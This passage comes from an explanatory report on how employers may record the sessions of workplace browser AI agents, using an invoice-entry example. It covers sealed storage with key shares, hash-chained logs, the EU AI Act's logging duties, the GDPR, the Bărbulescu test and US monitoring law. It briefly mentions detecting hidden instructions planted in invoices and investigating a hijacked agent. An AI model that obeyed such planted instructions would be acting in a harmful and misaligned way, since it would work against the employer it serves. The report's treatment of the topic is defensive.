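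A company can also keep the content but make it difficult to open. OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive content separately, under its own access controls, with a reference to it in the event record. The company could add a two-person seal:

1. At the end of the session, the software encrypts the page text with a new key and deletes the readable copy.
2. It splits the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. The finance manager, the privacy officer and a staff representative each hold one.
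3. If somebody disputes a claim, two of them combine their shares and open that session only.
4. The system logs who opened it and why.

With a third share, the company can still open the record if one holder leaves. The seal fails if two holders agree to misuse their shares, or if someone copies the text before encryption. The seal also slows urgent investigations, and it doesn't affect what the vendor keeps.

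### Showing that someone changed a log

Hash chaining can show whether anyone has edited the event records. A hash is a code, like the file fingerprint in the sample log entry, that software can compute from any data, including a log entry.

1. The software computes a hash of the first entry.
2. It combines that hash with the second entry and computes a new hash from both. It repeats this for every later entry.
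3. It sends the latest hash to someone who doesn't control the log, such as an outside auditor.
4. To check the log, the investigator recomputes the chain and compares the final hash with the auditor's copy.

If an administrator later changes the amount in entry 17 from £4,180 to £1,480, the hashes of entries 17 through 40 all change. The administrator could recompute them, but the hash of entry 40 would no longer match the auditor's copy.

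An entry can also include a hash of the sealed page text. The company can then delete the text on schedule without breaking the chain. The software should mix a random value into the hash and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess short content, such as a salary, and check each guess against the hash.

The chain shows when someone has changed an entry after the software recorded it, but it can't show whether the original entry was true. If the agent's software recorded an upload that never happened, the chain would preserve that false entry. Like OpenAI's unchangeable log files, the chain also can't reveal an action that the software never logged.

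### The least data for each purpose

| Purpose | Least data that serves it |
|---|---|
| Running the model | Pages the task requires, with placeholders for details the model doesn't need to read |
| Detecting harm during a task | A scan of each page and action, then only an alert with the time, origin and type of problem |
| Investigating a disputed action | Chained event records with typed amounts and file fingerprints, plus the sealed text of documents the agent copied from |
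| Fixing faults | The error and the steps before it, with pseudonyms or comparison facts in place of identities |
| Measuring product use | Totals with added noise |
| Training models | Invented pages and accounts, or redacted sessions that users have agreed to share |

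## Legal duties to keep logs and legal limits on monitoring

A company in the EU that has decided to keep event records and sealed page text has to check whether the law allows this and whether it requires the company to keep anything. For most office browser agents, the legal limits on monitoring currently matter more, because the EU's main duty to keep AI logs hasn't taken effect yet and will cover only certain systems.

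### Log duties under the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its logging rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those for selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The rules bind both the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the invoice errand, the provider would be a vendor such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and the deployer would be the employer.

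The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, it does not specify whether a log must include page text or only clicks.

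*Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Both articles let other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different period. Both cover only logs under the organisation's control. An employer would control any transcripts it exported from Anthropic's Compliance API, but presumably not a record that exists only on the vendor's servers. Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

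The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay is partly due to a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, with the rest still in development.

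An agent already on the market in December 2027 will come under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Vendors update their agents often, so they may well disagree with regulators about which update counts as a significant change.

### Whether an office agent is high-risk

The Act's list covers specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Copying invoices into an expense system isn't a listed use, so the purchasing department's agent seems to fall outside the duty to keep logs, even after 2027.

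The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) makes this less certain. Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. A browser agent could easily fit this description, since the same agent can sort invoices or job applications.

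DLA Piper reads the Act differently from the Commission. In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the firm argues that the user's choice of task determines a general tool's purpose, and that a user who chooses a high-risk task may take on the provider's duties. It acknowledges that the draft complicates this by creating a presumption against broadly marketed tools. The invoice agent stays outside the rules on the firm's reading, but the vendor's marketing could bring it inside on the Commission's, and the employer would then have to keep the logs under its control for six months. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

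Software that monitors employees is more likely to be high-risk than a browser agent. The European Commission counts AI systems intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, but exempts those that employers use only to protect company assets or meet legal obligations. A detector that scans invoices for hidden instructions should therefore be exempt. It would lose the exemption if a manager also used its output to compare how quickly employees process invoices.

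Risk scores are harder to classify. A security product might score employees by how often they approve dangerous actions. Such scoring protects company assets, but the draft gives employee risk profiling as an example of evaluating behaviour.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies regardless of the agent's status under the AI Act. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including an event log that identifies an employee only by number.

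Three of the GDPR's principles directly affect session records. Purpose limitation means that a company must state why it collects data and can't later use it for an incompatible purpose. If it keeps page text to investigate disputed claims, it shouldn't use that text in performance reviews. Data minimisation limits collection to what the purpose requires, so the company would struggle to justify keeping forty screenshots if the text of three invoices was enough. Storage limitation requires the company to delete personal data it no longer needs. The GDPR doesn't specify a number of days, so the company must choose a retention period and justify it.

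The company also needs a legal basis. Consent is usually a weak one at work because it has to be freely given, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers it unlikely that employees can refuse their employer without fear of the consequences. Employees can also withdraw consent at any time, so anyone under suspicion could stop the recording. One employee's consent doesn't cover the colleague whose hospital parking claim appears on the screen. So an employee who opts in to OpenAI's screen context capture may not have given the employer a valid legal basis for using the data.

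Most employers would rely on legitimate interests instead. The company would have to identify a real interest (such as tracing false expense claims), show that it needs the data for that purpose, and weigh its interest against the employees' rights.

The company would probably also need to complete a data protection impact assessment before it started recording. This is a written analysis of the planned recording, whether it is necessary, the risks to people and the safeguards. The GDPR requires one when the risk is likely to be high. EU regulators treat systematic monitoring, data about employees and new technology as signs of high risk, and two signs are usually enough to require an assessment. In December 2024 the French regulator, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring that included regular screenshots of employees' computers. The property company had not carried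 out an impact assessment.

When a vendor handles sessions only on the employer's instructions, the employer remains responsible for the purpose. A vendor that uses the same sessions for its own purposes, such as training models, needs its own legal basis.

### Regulators' guidance on agents

European regulators began publishing advice specifically about AI agents in 2026. Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe* reports that the UK regulator issued a short commentary in January, and that Spain's AEPD followed on 18 February with the first detailed guidance from a European data protection authority. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is a 71-page introduction to managing the issues agents raise, and doesn't assess whether particular uses comply with the law. The guide applies existing GDPR duties to features such as autonomy and memory,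 according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*.

In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, Minssen is less confident that the existing rules fit and argues that agents challenge the law's assumptions about consent and purpose limitation. The rules work reasonably well when an employee asks an agent to enter three named invoices, but if the request is to sort out the employee's inbox, nobody can say in advance whose data the agent will need.

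Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads GDPR supervision of several global technology companies, announced on 4 December that training AI models on private communications does not comply with the GDPR (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). Several companies had planned to do this and have now committed not to.

The Data Protection Commission also raised concerns about people whose messages can be read by the recipient's agent, since they are unlikely to know about the agent. The supplier's clerk would be in this position if the employee's agent had access to email. But the statement is mainly about training and doesn't settle whether an employer can keep a record of the clerk's message.

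### The Bărbulescu test

The European Court of Human Rights set out the leading test for workplace monitoring in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had asked an engineer to create a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. It recorded his messages for about a week, including private ones to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of company resources.

The company's rules banned personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether it had warned him in advance that it might read his messages. The Court ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence. It listed six factors for national courts to consider:

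| Factor | How it applies to agent records |
|---|---|
| Advance notice | Staff should know about the recording before it starts |
| Extent of the monitoring | A list of the agent's actions intrudes less than the content of every tab |
| The employer's reasons | Reading content requires a stronger reason than listing events |
| Less intrusive methods | The company could compare claims with the supplier's monthly statement |
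| Consequences for the employee | Using a record to dismiss someone is more serious than using it to correct a claim |
| Safeguards | A two-person seal prevents a manager from opening content alone |

The fourth factor is the hardest for the purchasing department. The supplier's statement would show the £4,180 error but not who made it or why, so the company can more easily justify keeping records to explain errors than searching them to find errors.

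The Court doesn't always require employers to give notice of monitoring. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), it accepted ten days of hidden filming in a supermarket whose manager reasonably suspected serious theft. That ruling gives little support to a company that wants to record every agent session permanently.

In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to let an employer rely on evidence from software that logged all of an employee's keystrokes and took regular screenshots. The employer had used the software without a concrete suspicion of serious misconduct. A log of everything typed in the browser would come close to this kind of monitoring, so it is safer to record only what the agent types.

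German employers also need the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before they introduce technology that can monitor behaviour. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court decided that a company didn't need this agreement to let employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer couldn't see how they used it. Central logging would probably have changed the result. Employers may therefore find it legally simpler to allow personal accounts, even though these give them no logs and put company data under consumer terms.

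The AI Act doesn't override such national protections, because Article 2(11) allows laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### Monitoring law in the United States

US law generally gives employers more freedom. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 prohibits intercepting the contents of electronic communications, but allows it if one party has consented in advance and the interception has no criminal or otherwise wrongful purpose. An employee's consent can therefore be enough even if the supplier's clerk knows nothing about the monitoring. Employers usually obtain that consent through a computer-use policy. Some states are stricter. California, for example, requires every party's consent to record a confidential communication.

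Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor employees' email, phone or internet use to tell new employees in writing, obtain their acknowledgment and display a notice at work. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. The law exempts systems that manage the volume or type of traffic, don't target individuals and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. A general scan for malicious pages might qualify, but a log that the company uses to find out who entered a particular figure probably wouldn't. The law does little to limit what employers can record once they have given notice.

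### The Chrome Web Store's rules

Google sets its own rules for extensions in the Chrome Web Store, wherever their users live. The rules cover both agents such as Claude in Chrome and monitoring extensions. A developer can use people's data only to fulfil the extension's single stated purpose or to improve how it does so. The developer can transfer data to others only for that purpose or under a few exceptions, such as legal compliance and fraud protection, and can't sell it to data brokers or use it for personalised advertising.

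Google also allows people to read the data only if the user agrees to let them read specific data, if security or the law requires it, or if the data is aggregated, anonymous and used for internal operations. The security exception covers investigating a hijacked agent but not routinely reading employees' sessions. The rules are less clear about monitoring extensions that an employer installs, because the employee is the user but the employer made the choice.

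It is also unclear whether vendors may train models on browser sessions. A vendor could argue that the training improves the agent, but that justification is harder to defend if the resulting model also powers unrelated products.

The store's rules also require developers to request the narrowest permissions their features need, and prohibit requesting permissions for features that don't exist yet. Anthropic describes the nativeMessaging permission as preparation for a future capability, which would be hard to reconcile with the second rule. But Anthropic's guide also indicates that the feature already works, which would make the permission easier to justify.

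Google enforces the rules by reviewing extensions, and can reject or remove them and suspend their developers. But according to Koi, the Urban VPN extension was collecting AI conversations while it had a "Featured" badge, which Google awards after a manual review. The store's rules don't cover auto browse, which is part of Chrome, or an extension that an employer distributes to managed computers from its own server.

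### What the invoice company could keep

If the purchasing department is in Germany and its agent isn't high-risk, the company could reasonably defend keeping the following records. Only the eight-year period comes from statute, and the others are judgments that the company's impact assessment would have to support.

| Record | Justification | Period |
|---|---|---|
| The invoices and related accounting documents | German tax and commercial law | Eight years |
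| The agent's actions, with amounts typed and file fingerprints | Explaining disputed claims | Up to one year |
| Sealed text of the invoices the agent copied | Finding hidden instructions or reading errors | 60 days, longer for a disputed claim |
| Security alerts | Investigating possible attacks | Until someone has reviewed them, longer for a real attack |
| Screenshots of every step | Hard to justify when the text is available | None by default |

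The company should shorten the 60-day period if nearly all disputes arise within two weeks.

The one-year period is more open to challenge. France's CNIL recommends keeping logs of access to personal data for six months to a year. Italy's regulator advised in 2024 that employers should generally keep employees' email metadata for no more than 21 days, unless they can justify a longer period and follow the procedure in labour law. The two recommendations concern different kinds of log, but a company with offices in both countries may not be able to satisfy both regulators with a single retention period.

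If the agent were high-risk, the event records would meet the AI Act's six-month minimum. The company could still delete page text after 60 days only if that text didn't count as part of the automatically generated log, and Article 12 doesn't make clear whether it does.

Before the recording starts, the company has to explain it to staff. The core of the notice could be quite short:

> When the browser agent works for you, we record the sites it opens, the amounts it enters and the files it uploads. We keep these records for up to one year. We keep sealed copies of invoices for 60 days, or longer if someone disputes a claim. Two authorised people must agree before anyone opens a sealed copy. We do not use these records to assess your performance.

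The full notice would also have to identify the legal basis, the agent's vendor and any transfer of data outside the EU, and explain employees' rights to object and to complain to a regulator. The company should inform suppliers too, perhaps through the privacy notice in their portal accounts or contracts.

Employees can also request a copy of their personal data, and the company normally has one month to respond. If the company accused an employee of inflating the invoice to £4,180, the employee could request the log entry showing that the agent typed the figure.
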